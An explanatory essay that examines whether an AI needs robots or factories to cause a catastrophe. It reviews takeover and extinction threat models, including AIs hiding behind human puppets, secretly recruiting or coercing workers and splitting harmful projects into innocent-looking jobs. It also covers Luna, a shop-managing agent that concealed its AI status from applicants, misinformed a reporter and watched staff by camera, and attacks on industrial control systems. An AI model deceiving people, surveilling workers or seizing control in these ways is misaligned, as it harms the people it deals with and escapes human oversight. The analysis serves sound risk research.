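# Robots, factories and whether AI needs them to cause a catastrophe

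## What does the argument claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take in data and produce data, such as text, pictures, computer code or streams of numbers. Catastrophes harm people, buildings and supplies of food, water and power. Several writers on the dangers of AI therefore conclude that the risk from software becomes catastrophic only when AI controls machinery on a large scale, including robots, chemical plants, power stations and computer chip factories. Some of them find this reassuring because such machinery is expensive and slow to build. Others expect AI to control it before long.

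### Actuators and control loops

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a valve, a motor or a robot arm. In a heating system with a thermostat, the boiler's gas valve is an actuator. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature and, if the room is too cold, sends a small current that opens the valve. The boiler burns gas, the room warms up and the thermostat measures again. Engineers call this repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and adjusting a control loop. The idea dates back at least to ancient Alexandria, where a water clock had a float valve much like the one in a modern toilet, and historians often consider it the first feedback mechanism, according to the Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*.

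A chemical reactor works on the same principle, but a failure is more dangerous. Suppose the reaction in a tank gives off heat, and cold water runs through a jacket around the tank to remove it. A sensor reads the temperature every second. A controller compares the reading with a target of, say, 80°C, and if the tank is too hot, it opens the cooling valve from 40 to 55 per cent. One wrong number in a computer can be enough to close the valve instead. The reaction then heats itself and speeds up as it gets hotter, and the pressure may burst the tank unless separate safety equipment stops the process first.

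An AI system could enter the loop at several points. It could advise an operator, who then decides whether to adjust the valve. It could change the target and leave the controller to adjust the valve, or it could send the signal to the valve itself. Physical control means the ability of an AI system to direct actuators without a person carrying out or approving each action. Changing the target and signalling the valve directly both count as physical control, but advising an operator does not.

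### The premises

Writers who use the argument seldom state all of it, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The output of an AI system is information.
2. A catastrophe requires somebody or something to move matter: to spread a pathogen, burst a tank or cut off the water.
3. The routes open to software alone, chiefly persuading, paying or deceiving people, are too weak to bring a catastrophe about.
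4. Therefore wide control of machinery is the decisive step, and AI risk becomes catastrophic when AI acquires it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) come close to stating both in *Embodied AI*, a survey of the risks from AI with a body, when they write that virtual AI can cause harm "but not directly in the physical world". The word "directly" is a problem because it allows two readings of the whole argument.

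On the trivial reading, all harm is physical in the end. That is true of AI, and it is equally true of a dictator who orders a massacre by telephone. The dictator's output is information too, and nobody thinks less of the danger for that reason. On the substantive reading, AI must command its own machines, and people acting on its instructions do not count. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of robots, draw this line when they define physical AI: it has at least one actuator, acts with some autonomy, and does not work through human intermediaries. (They are marking out a field of research. They do not say that AI without actuators is harmless.)

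The second premise is trivially true, so any substantive conclusion depends on the third. The journalist Timothy B. Lee defended the third premise in a 2023 article in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He argued that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. In the comments, he argued that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers would need a permit for its weapons factory, and that the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. He expected the skilled workers to guess what they were building, and some to report it. Building the factory on a deserted island, he added, would first require a port and an airport. One reader replied that people already earn money in remote jobs and use it to hire others in cities they will never visit, and that an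 AI could do the same.

These two points address somewhat different cases. Lee's point is strong against an AI trying to raise an army in secret, but much weaker against one that needs a few people to do a few ordinary-looking jobs. The premise is also vague about what "software alone" means. A program that breaks into the computers of a waterworks starts without any machinery but gains control of a good deal of it. A defender can reply that the program has now acquired physical control, as the argument requires. That reply saves the conclusion, but it also means that an AI might complete the decisive step in an afternoon, without any new robots.

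### Which catastrophe, and what part machines play in it

"Catastrophe" covers three outcomes that would require very different machinery: mass harm, in which many people die, lasting control, in which AI holds power over people indefinitely, and extinction, in which everyone dies and AI survives. Much of the literature doesn't distinguish between them. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog essay by Holden Karnofsky, counts humanity as defeated if AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain us all. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. Such a failure could lead to any of the three outcomes. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk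 case* is more careful and separates rapid destruction from a gradual build-up of power and resources.

There is a wide gap between mass harm and extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to look for a way AI could kill everyone. They judged that firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team did not rule out extinction, however. They thought a combination of engineered pathogens might come close if the AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves, and that a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases would make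 the planet uninhabitable.

The word "decisive" in the conclusion is just as vague. It could mean that physical control is necessary for the outcome, or that it is sufficient. It could also mean that the outcome can happen with or without physical control, but the spread of machinery determines how soon.

If Vermeer's team is right, control of robots and factories would not be enough for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need an objective that led to extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. They concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. Mass harm would require less. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots, drones and driverless vehicles deliver explosives to the hundreds of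 oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where a million people live or work, while other vehicles block the roads against the emergency services. The scenario comes with no estimate of its likelihood and assumes the explosives are available, but it shows how control of enough ordinary machines might provide most of what is needed to cause mass harm. The claim that an AI would need robots is harder to defend for mass harm, because people have so often carried out mass killings on somebody else's orders.

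There are two separate reasons to think that extinction requires physical control. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could kill everyone and itself without robots, but that to outlive humanity and rule the planet, it would need machines to supply its electricity and replace its human workers. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) calls an AI that could survive and multiply without humans "self-sufficient". Vermeer's reason is that society would collapse before the last people died, so the AI would have to kill the survivors with no one left to help it. The first reason follows almost directly from the definition of extinction, which includes the AI's survival. The second is a factual claim about how hard survivors are to reach, and it would apply even to an AI that did not preserve itself.

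The same essay holds that AI could keep lasting control without robots by enslaving people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do exactly as it tells them. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he doubts people would put up with it.

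If robots and factories affect only how soon an AI could cause a catastrophe, the disagreement is about timing, and estimates vary widely. One guess, in the essay on robotic infrastructure, is that an AI in secret control of one country might need about a year for robots to build the robots it requires, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person to the hundred million or more that would be needed. Much depends on whether an "industrial explosion" is possible, meaning fast, compounding growth once machines build the machines.

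### Four routes from software to matter

In AI-directed human labour, people do physical work on an AI's instructions, without necessarily knowing whose plan they are serving. This option has never depended on robots. Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and sincere promises of good treatment as ways to recruit people. One of Lee's readers pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers already take goods off shelves and pack them at a machine's direction, and would notice nothing if the instructions served a new purpose. Lee is sceptical of claims about superhuman persuasion. He wrote to readers of a later article in Understanding AI that people listen to those they trust, and that an AI starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone face to face.

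An AI could also act through plants that computers already run. The computers and networks that run the control loops of a plant or a power grid are called an industrial control system. An AI that broke into such a system, or that the owner had installed there, would have actuators without building any. In one scenario from RAND, AI controls the systems behind water and power supplies as well as robots and drones.

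Robots can move around, and the more general ones can do many jobs. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues count drones and self-driving cars as robots, and compare the world's robots to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be AI. They warn that a single software update may one day be enough to make millions of these machines serve an adversary.

The most speculative of the four is new technology that copies itself, either microscopic machines or engineered organisms. An AI might design them and order the DNA for the first ones from a commercial laboratory. The essay on robotic infrastructure explains that such machines are attractive because they could grow unseen within weeks and would not depend on people, whereas an army of ordinary robots would draw an attack before it was complete. The essay concedes that many people find both nanotechnology and superintelligence improbable,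 and the two together even less likely, so it works out a scenario with neither. Cotra takes the possibility seriously and imagines AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research. Lee does not rule it out but thinks it might take decades.

Working through people is the only one of the four routes that leaves an AI without physical control. On the substantive reading, therefore, the argument is that an AI could not cause a catastrophe through people alone. Self-copying technology is hard to classify, because somebody in a laboratory would probably have to make the first batch.

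### Where the argument came from

The fear of rebellious machines is older than the computer. In Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920), which coined the word "robot", a factory manager promises an end to poverty, but the robots destroy humanity. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to the human species in a *Wired* article that Edge's *The Myth Of AI* calls highly influential. In both cases the danger is physical from the start. The question of how software would gain a physical form became pressing when philosophers such as Nick Bostrom of Oxford began to write about the dangers of superior intelligence itself.

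Lee answered Bostrom in 2014 in the online magazine Vox. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises his five reasons, two of which concern machinery. The first is that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Robots complex enough to take over this work would need other robots to service them, and so on without end. Life did not have this problem, he argues, because it began with the cell, a simple unit that copies itself. The second is that any plausible plan to take over the world needs the cooperation of thousands of people, and a computer would be no better than a human villain at getting it.

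The regress is weaker than it looks, because it ends once a group of machines can together build and repair every machine in the group, much as doctors treat other doctors. Lee had shown that such a group would be hard to build, which is a reason to expect it late. By 2026, in his conversation with Cotra, he was basing his argument on cost, durability and repair, and gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten. She also said that AI seems to need to be self-sufficient to cause extinction, and Lee did not object.

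Sceptics and worried researchers can share the premise because they draw opposite advice from it. Lee advises keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure and worrying less about whether anyone builds a hostile AI. Linch, in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, expects superhuman AIs to control robots and other machines, and treats this as a reason for alarm. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* likewise holds that a general AI "would not be just software", since it could staff and defend a whole robotic industry. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, keeps the premise while giving up another ground for doubt, the belief that machine learning was not on track to produce real minds. Constantin still maintains that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it, and so rejects what critics call "thinkism", the belief that thought alone can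 solve such problems.

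## Could AI act through people instead of robots?

The most common reply to the argument that AI needs robots to cause a catastrophe is that AI can already pay, persuade or deceive people into doing physical tasks for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that when an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) hires someone through an online labour platform, it gains all of that person's physical abilities, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face.

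An AI could plainly use a person instead of a robot for a single errand. Whether it could cause a catastrophe this way depends on how many people it needs, how skilled they must be, how much of the plan they can work out, and how long they must keep cooperating.

### Scenarios that start with people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, defend a strong form of the reply in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book concerns a future superintelligence that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, and three chapters tell the story of a fictional AI named Sable. As Kraus (2025) summarizes the plot in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later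 invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants. For the first half of the story, it has no machinery of its own and depends on laboratories and an economy that people built and run. According to the book's online supplement, *We'd Lose*, the printed chapter answers the question of how an AI "stuck inside a computer" could threaten anyone. The supplement then discusses technologies that an advanced AI might develop.

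In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the AI needs people only for a short time, since they expect a superintelligence to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools. Kraus doubts it would go so smoothly. Laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read an AI's emails and social media posts for signs of a plot. Kraus also finds it implausible that a plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI. The point about emails is the most relevant here, because an AI that recruits people has to write to them, and any of them can show the messages to someone else.

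Alexey Turchin's essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario without superintelligence or microscopic machines, so the AI relies much more on people. It first takes power in one country by manipulating people and cooperating with them. It might advise a politician who wins an election and then follows its advice, run an electronic system of government, or stage a military coup. Turchin thinks it unlikely that anyone would put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because nuclear forces are so averse to risk, but an AI that had captured the government would get the weapons anyway. The AI then builds robots in that country, including humanoid ones to operate machines designed for people. It attacks other countries and kills most of humanity only after it has built these robots.

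Turchin limits the takeover to one country because a method that works under one system of government may fail under another. For example, a secret adviser might work in North Korea, and a puppet politician might work in the United States. The AI would have to stay hidden behind its human puppets, since nobody would welcome its rule. Meanwhile, other AIs might take over other countries.

This scenario depends mostly on the takeover, which is the part Turchin explains least, referring only to "some social manipulation technology". Lee's objection that people listen to those they trust, and that an AI starts with no friends, still applies. But it is weaker here than one might expect, because if the AI has won over a president, the soldiers and officials need only trust the president. The AI would then have to keep the loyalty of one ambitious person who may be able to have it switched off.

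### Agents that hire and manage people

Companies have begun to test whether AI agents can manage people, though so far only a handful at a time. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an agent run a vending machine business in its office. Anthropic concluded that such agents needed substantial human support even with better tools, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of the start-up Andon Labs, said the early vending agents kept buying stock because they did not understand how close they were to bankruptcy.

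Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of whole businesses. In San Francisco it signed a three-year lease on a shop, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. PYMNTS reports that Luna had also told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not, and had tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while struggling with a website's country menu.

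The first dismissal shows how much help Luna needed. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept giving warnings and arranging training. Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

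A second agent, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. It uses Google's Gemini model and instructs the baristas through the messaging service Slack. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona started capably, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff and obtaining a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it failed to order bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. By May it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, adds that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode.

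Recruiting people was one of the easier tasks for the agents. The café's agent posted the job adverts, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026). Luna did not tell some applicants that it was an AI when it judged that this would put them off, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. The agents were bad at remembering what they had done weeks before and at understanding rooms they had never been in. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the over-ordering on the limited amount of text the model can process at once. An AI with these weaknesses could hardly run a conspiracy, but they are weaknesses of software, and a better memory would fix some of them without any new hardware.

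Andon Labs is responsible for both agents. It formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so they work for a human-run company that uses an AI manager. The website RentAHuman comes closer to the case that worries people. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in February 2026 so that agents could post jobs, choose applicants and pay them without a person handling each step.

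*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected all 303 jobs that were publicly visible on one day that month. The median pay was $25. A third of the jobs were posted through the channels meant for software, although a person may have been behind any of them. The site marked only 37 as completed, and 35 of those had no worker listed. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Still, many people were willing to do the work, and the 303 jobs drew more than 50,000 applications.

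By October 2026, 676 of the site's 779 listings were still labelled "human" and only 72 named an agent, according to a count by the researcher Iman YeckehZaare cited in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026). Nobody can check these labels. In the February sample, every job that arrived through the software channels was also labelled "human", so Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that workers have no reliable way to tell who or what is employing them. Liteplo confirms that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

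A job listing in Porto offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it. It gave no reason, and someone did it. This suggests that people will do a small, legal, pointless job for a stranger without an explanation. It doesn't refute Lee's expectation that skilled workers would guess they were building a weapons factory, because walking in circles is harmless and there was nothing to guess. But an AI that could divide a harmful project into enough jobs of this kind might never need to lie about any of them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, therefore recommends that job sites screen for harmful combinations of harmless-looking steps, which is much harder than screening single listings.

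Some abuse is already happening. Mehta and Deshkumar found people offering money for fake accounts and for someone to impersonate another person. The clear cases pointed to human customers using the site's automation. The evidence of agents acting on their own was weaker and consisted of a coding assistant's account that posted small subtasks and an agent that requested an urgent delivery. Seven simple screening rules caught 52 suspicious listings with one false alarm, so a site could stop the crudest abuse with little effort.

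### Advice without skilled hands

Most of the things people fear from AI would require more than errands anyone can do. The best evidence on harder work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help beginners with demanding laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

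The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, three of which formed the core of the procedure. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

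Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant, although the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest in keeping cells alive, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, and it became significant when the researchers looked only at people who had attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful hand technique.

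The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few finishers, they had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI slightly hindered people, to 2.62 times.

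The trial suggests that AI could not rely on untrained people to do skilled laboratory work. Nine in ten beginners failed even with the laboratory and materials provided, and guidance from the models was not enough. One likely reason is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but that is not written down. AI advice can help much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

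The trial is weak evidence about later models. The AI group used models from mid-2025, which AI companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. Participants also asked for advice when they thought they needed it, and 40 per cent of the AI group never sent the model a picture of their work. Nobody in the trial had an AI that watched through a camera and corrected each movement as it happened.

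An AI could also hire professionals instead of beginners, who may suspect nothing but fail at the work. Professionals already have the skill, but they are also the people most likely to recognise what they are making, and they might refuse or call the police. The AI could try to get around this by giving several experts an innocent-looking piece each, but it would then have more people to coordinate and more chances for something to go wrong.

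### Thousands of workers, or tens of millions?

An AI might need only a few people for a single attack. It would need many more to run a society, or even to keep its own computers going, and Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how many. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, including those who mine the materials, make the chips and keep the power on, and Lee does not dispute this.

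Cotra asks how far that number could fall before it reaches zero. She imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, while perhaps a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces fill the gaps. People fill similar gaps in almost fully automated factories by picking things up and putting them down. Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people. He argues that if a thousand were enough, the AI could manage without them by using poor robots and replacing each one when it broke.

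The disagreement is largely about where the work has to be done. Lee lists jobs such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. A machine may do 99 per cent of such a job, but somebody has to be there for the rest, so an AI that needs a material from a mine in Chile needs a person at that mine.

As a rough illustration, suppose the AI economy now needs 30 million workers and machines take over 99 per cent of their work. The rest would occupy 300,000 people full time. To reduce that to 3,000, machines would have to do 99.99 per cent of the work. In either case, more people would be needed if the work were spread across many places, as it is now, because a mine that needs a person for an hour a day still needs someone who lives nearby. Lee's argument looks stronger while the AI depends on the world's existing mines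 and cable routes. Cotra's number becomes more plausible if the AI can redesign its supply chain around a few sites, or if general-purpose robots can handle the odd jobs that specialised machines don't do.

### Would people go on obeying?

A smaller workforce would also be easier to keep obedient. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. A group of that size could live in one guarded compound. If the AI needed tens of millions of people in dozens of countries, they would have to keep working while their neighbours, unions and governments found out what was happening.

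The trials so far can't show whether Lee is right to doubt that people would put up with such a life, because nobody in them had a reason to rebel. Both businesses operate under ordinary employment law, so the staff can quit. The baristas in Stockholm mocked Mona by setting up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see its strangest purchases, but they still followed its orders.

Without robots, an AI that ruled by force would need human police and guards, and it would have to keep them loyal, as human dictators do. It might be better at watching them than any dictator. Luna already supervises its staff through security cameras, which the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records as a harm to the workers. An earpiece used to relay orders could also be used to check whether the wearer obeys them.

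A workers' strike would hurt an AI more than it would hurt a human ruler. Turchin notes that an AI needs a constant supply of electricity, while people can live without it, and that an AI confined to a few data centres is vulnerable to sabotage and air strikes. The workers at its power stations could shut it down by walking out, if they could agree to and were willing to endure the blackout themselves. An AI might avoid a strike by governing well enough that most people prefer to keep it, or by acting through a human leader they already obey.

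### What human hands could bring about

People have often killed on orders, so an AI could cause mass harm through them by supplying only the plan, the money or the encouragement. The argument's third premise, that persuading, paying and deceiving people is too weak a route, is therefore false as a general claim about this outcome. How likely an AI is to succeed is a separate question. The agents in these trials could not keep a café supplied with bread, and an attack that called for rare skills would face the trade-off between beginners and experts, though a scheme that needed only ordinary abilities would not.

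An AI might be able to maintain lasting control using only human labor, but it would need a great many people indefinitely. Turchin thinks enslaving people would be enough, but does not explain who would guard them. A hidden AI that governed through human leaders would avoid that problem for as long as it stayed hidden.

Extinction is different, because the human workers would die too and the AI would have to carry on without them. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people would tend to die as a side effect of AIs using the world's resources for their own purposes. By then, something other than people must be doing the digging, building and repairing. The book has microscopic factories in place before the last humans die, and Turchin's essay has robots. People could still do much of the work of building these machines, and they might believe throughout that they were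 working for their own government or an ordinary company.

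## How much harm could come through plants that computers already run?

An AI would need neither hired workers nor new robots if it could take over machinery that computers already operate. Industrial control systems run refineries, chemical works, power grids and waterworks worldwide, and some of these sites hold enough toxic or explosive material to kill thousands of people. Engineers design these sites so that one wrong signal should not release the material. The harm a human or AI intruder could do depends largely on how many of the precautions rely on software.

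### Layers of protection

In the reactor described earlier, cold water carries off the heat of a reaction that should stay at 80°C. On an ordinary day, the control system holds the temperature near this target and nothing else has to act. If the temperature climbs anyway, an alarm sounds, and an operator has some minutes to restore the cooling or stop the reaction. If the operator fails, the safety instrumented system shuts the process down. This system is separate equipment with its own sensors, controller and valves, and it acts when the process leaves safe limits, whatever the main control system does. Engineers usually design it so that a power cut or a broken part also shuts the process down.

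The remaining layers use no software, so nobody can reprogram them. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the tank overcomes it, and the contents then escape to equipment that burns or neutralises them. The valve may not work if the owner neglects to maintain the spring. Walls around the tank catch spilled liquid, and open land between the plant and the nearest houses gives a gas cloud room to thin out.

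To estimate how often everything will fail together, engineers take the frequency of the initiating event, the fault that starts the trouble, and multiply it by each layer's chance of failing when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Operators mishandle the alarm one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year, or one in a million years of operation. If the world had 10,000 such reactors, one would burst about once a century.

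The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Here the alarm and the safety instrumented system both depend on software, since an operator can respond only to what the screen shows. If one cause disables both, each has a failure probability of 1, and the risk becomes 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand a year. The same 10,000 reactors would then have ten accidents a year. Even a 1 per cent chance that a common cause had disabled both layers when the cooling failed would raise the risk to about 11 times the original figure.

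An intruder also changes the first number. The 0.1 reflects how often pumps break and people make mistakes, but an intruder could stop the cooling on purpose. If it also disabled both software layers, only the relief valve would be left, with its one-in-a-hundred chance of failing. An attack on a single plant would probably not burst the tank. If the intruder stopped the cooling and disabled the software at 100 plants, the chance of at least one burst tank would be about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and a real valve might fail more often in conditions that its designers never considered.

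The layers would also catch many mistakes made by an AI that the owner had installed, like the AIs that already run a few distillation columns. They would respond to a bad decision by the AI as they would to any other control fault, provided that the AI had no access to the safety equipment.

### What intrusions have damaged so far

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing that year.

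Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported in 2014 that an intrusion at a steel mill had left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace properly, causing what it called massive damage. The agency did not name the mill or say how long repairs took. Accounts differ on the damage from a June 2022 attack on the Khuzestan Steel Company in Iran. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow released security-camera footage that appears to show molten steel spilling across the floor and starting a fire. The company announced that it would stop work until further notice, but its chief executive said the attack had failed and had not damaged production, so the recovery time is uncertain.

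Attacks on Ukraine's power grid affected far more people but did less lasting damage. In December 2015 about 225,000 customers lost electricity for up to six hours. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, though the control centres were still not fully working two months later. A year after the first attack, another cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. The security company Dragos concluded that the attackers had tried and failed to damage equipment, which would have prolonged the outage.

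The most relevant case for the risk calculation is Triton, malware that reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. The safety equipment detected a fault and shut the plant down, once in June and again in August. The owner lost production, but nobody was hurt and nothing had to be rebuilt. US prosecutors later said that the attackers had designed the malware to stop the safety system from working. If they had succeeded, the plant would have lost a layer of protection that engineers had counted on to be independent of the control system.

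None of these attacks killed anyone, as far as the public record shows, partly because they were hard to carry out. Governments or groups with unusual resources appear to have been behind most of them, and some still did much less than the attackers intended. But the attackers may also have held back. States risk retaliation, and Predatory Sparrow said it had timed its attack to spare the workers. The record is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to break machinery than of what an attacker without such restraint would attempt.

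### Bhopal

The best evidence of the worst that one plant can do comes from an accident in which computers played no part. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous gas, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide factory in the Indian city of Bhopal. Water had entered a storage tank and set off a reaction that generated its own heat. The gas drifted over crowded settlements beside the factory while people slept.

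The first official count was 2,259 deaths. The state government later confirmed 3,787, and some estimates that include deaths from injuries over the following years exceed 15,000. India's government told a court in 2006 that the leak had injured more than 550,000 people.

The factory had layers of protection on paper, but its managers had switched off the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cold, the tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber for neutralising the gas did not stop the release. Union Carbide has always blamed a worker for deliberately letting in the water, while its critics blame poor maintenance. In either case, years of cost-cutting had weakened several layers together, which makes a risk calculation that treats them as independent unreliable. The cost-cutting also affected equipment that an intruder could not have reached through a computer.

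Few places today combine as much poison, as little protection and as many people living nearby as Bhopal did. Nearly 12,000 sites in the United States hold enough hazardous chemicals that federal rules require a risk plan, but most could not cause a disaster on that scale. Bhopal gives a rough idea of the most harm a single chemical plant could do. A burst dam could kill more people, and a nuclear accident could make a larger area uninhabitable.

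### Many plants at once

To cause disasters at many sites, an attacker would need access to them, a weakness they share, and a way of causing harm that works at each one. The last is usually the hardest. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers worldwide, by the security company Symantec's count, but its only known physical damage was at Natanz. Its makers had designed it for the equipment at that plant. Two factories may use the same model of controller, one to heat milk and the other to make chlorine. A command that causes a disaster at the chlorine factory may only spoil a batch of milk at the other.

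Hackers have already gained access to many sites. In July 2026 they carried out a coordinated attack on American waterworks, and some utilities had to run their equipment by hand and tell customers to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Iowa Public Radio's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reported more than 30 targeted water systems in Minnesota alone. *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (Sganga, 2026) cited officials' suspicions and unnamed sources for a possible link to hackers backed by Iran, with which the United States was at war. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) eventually put the number of targeted water systems that were exposed to the internet at more than 100 (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA*).

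The effects were small for an attack on so many places. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials issued the boil-water notices as a precaution (Sabin, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026). Two New Jersey utilities lost their automated systems and temporarily could not monitor their equipment, but they switched to manual operation and reported no interruption in supply (ABC13 Houston, *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran*, 2026). Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the country's wider electricity supply.

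A shared weakness is more worrying when it also affects safety equipment. In August 2026 five US agencies warned of a hacking campaign against a family of programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run control loops. Paganini (2026), in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, notes that the advisory covered every generation of the family, including models built for safety systems. A plant that buys its control and safety models from one manufacturer may have less independence between its layers than the risk calculation assumes. The agencies said the hackers were using AI-written scripts to scout for targets and develop their tools. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* reports that the agencies listed damaged equipment and injured workers as possible effects, not as harm that had already occurred.

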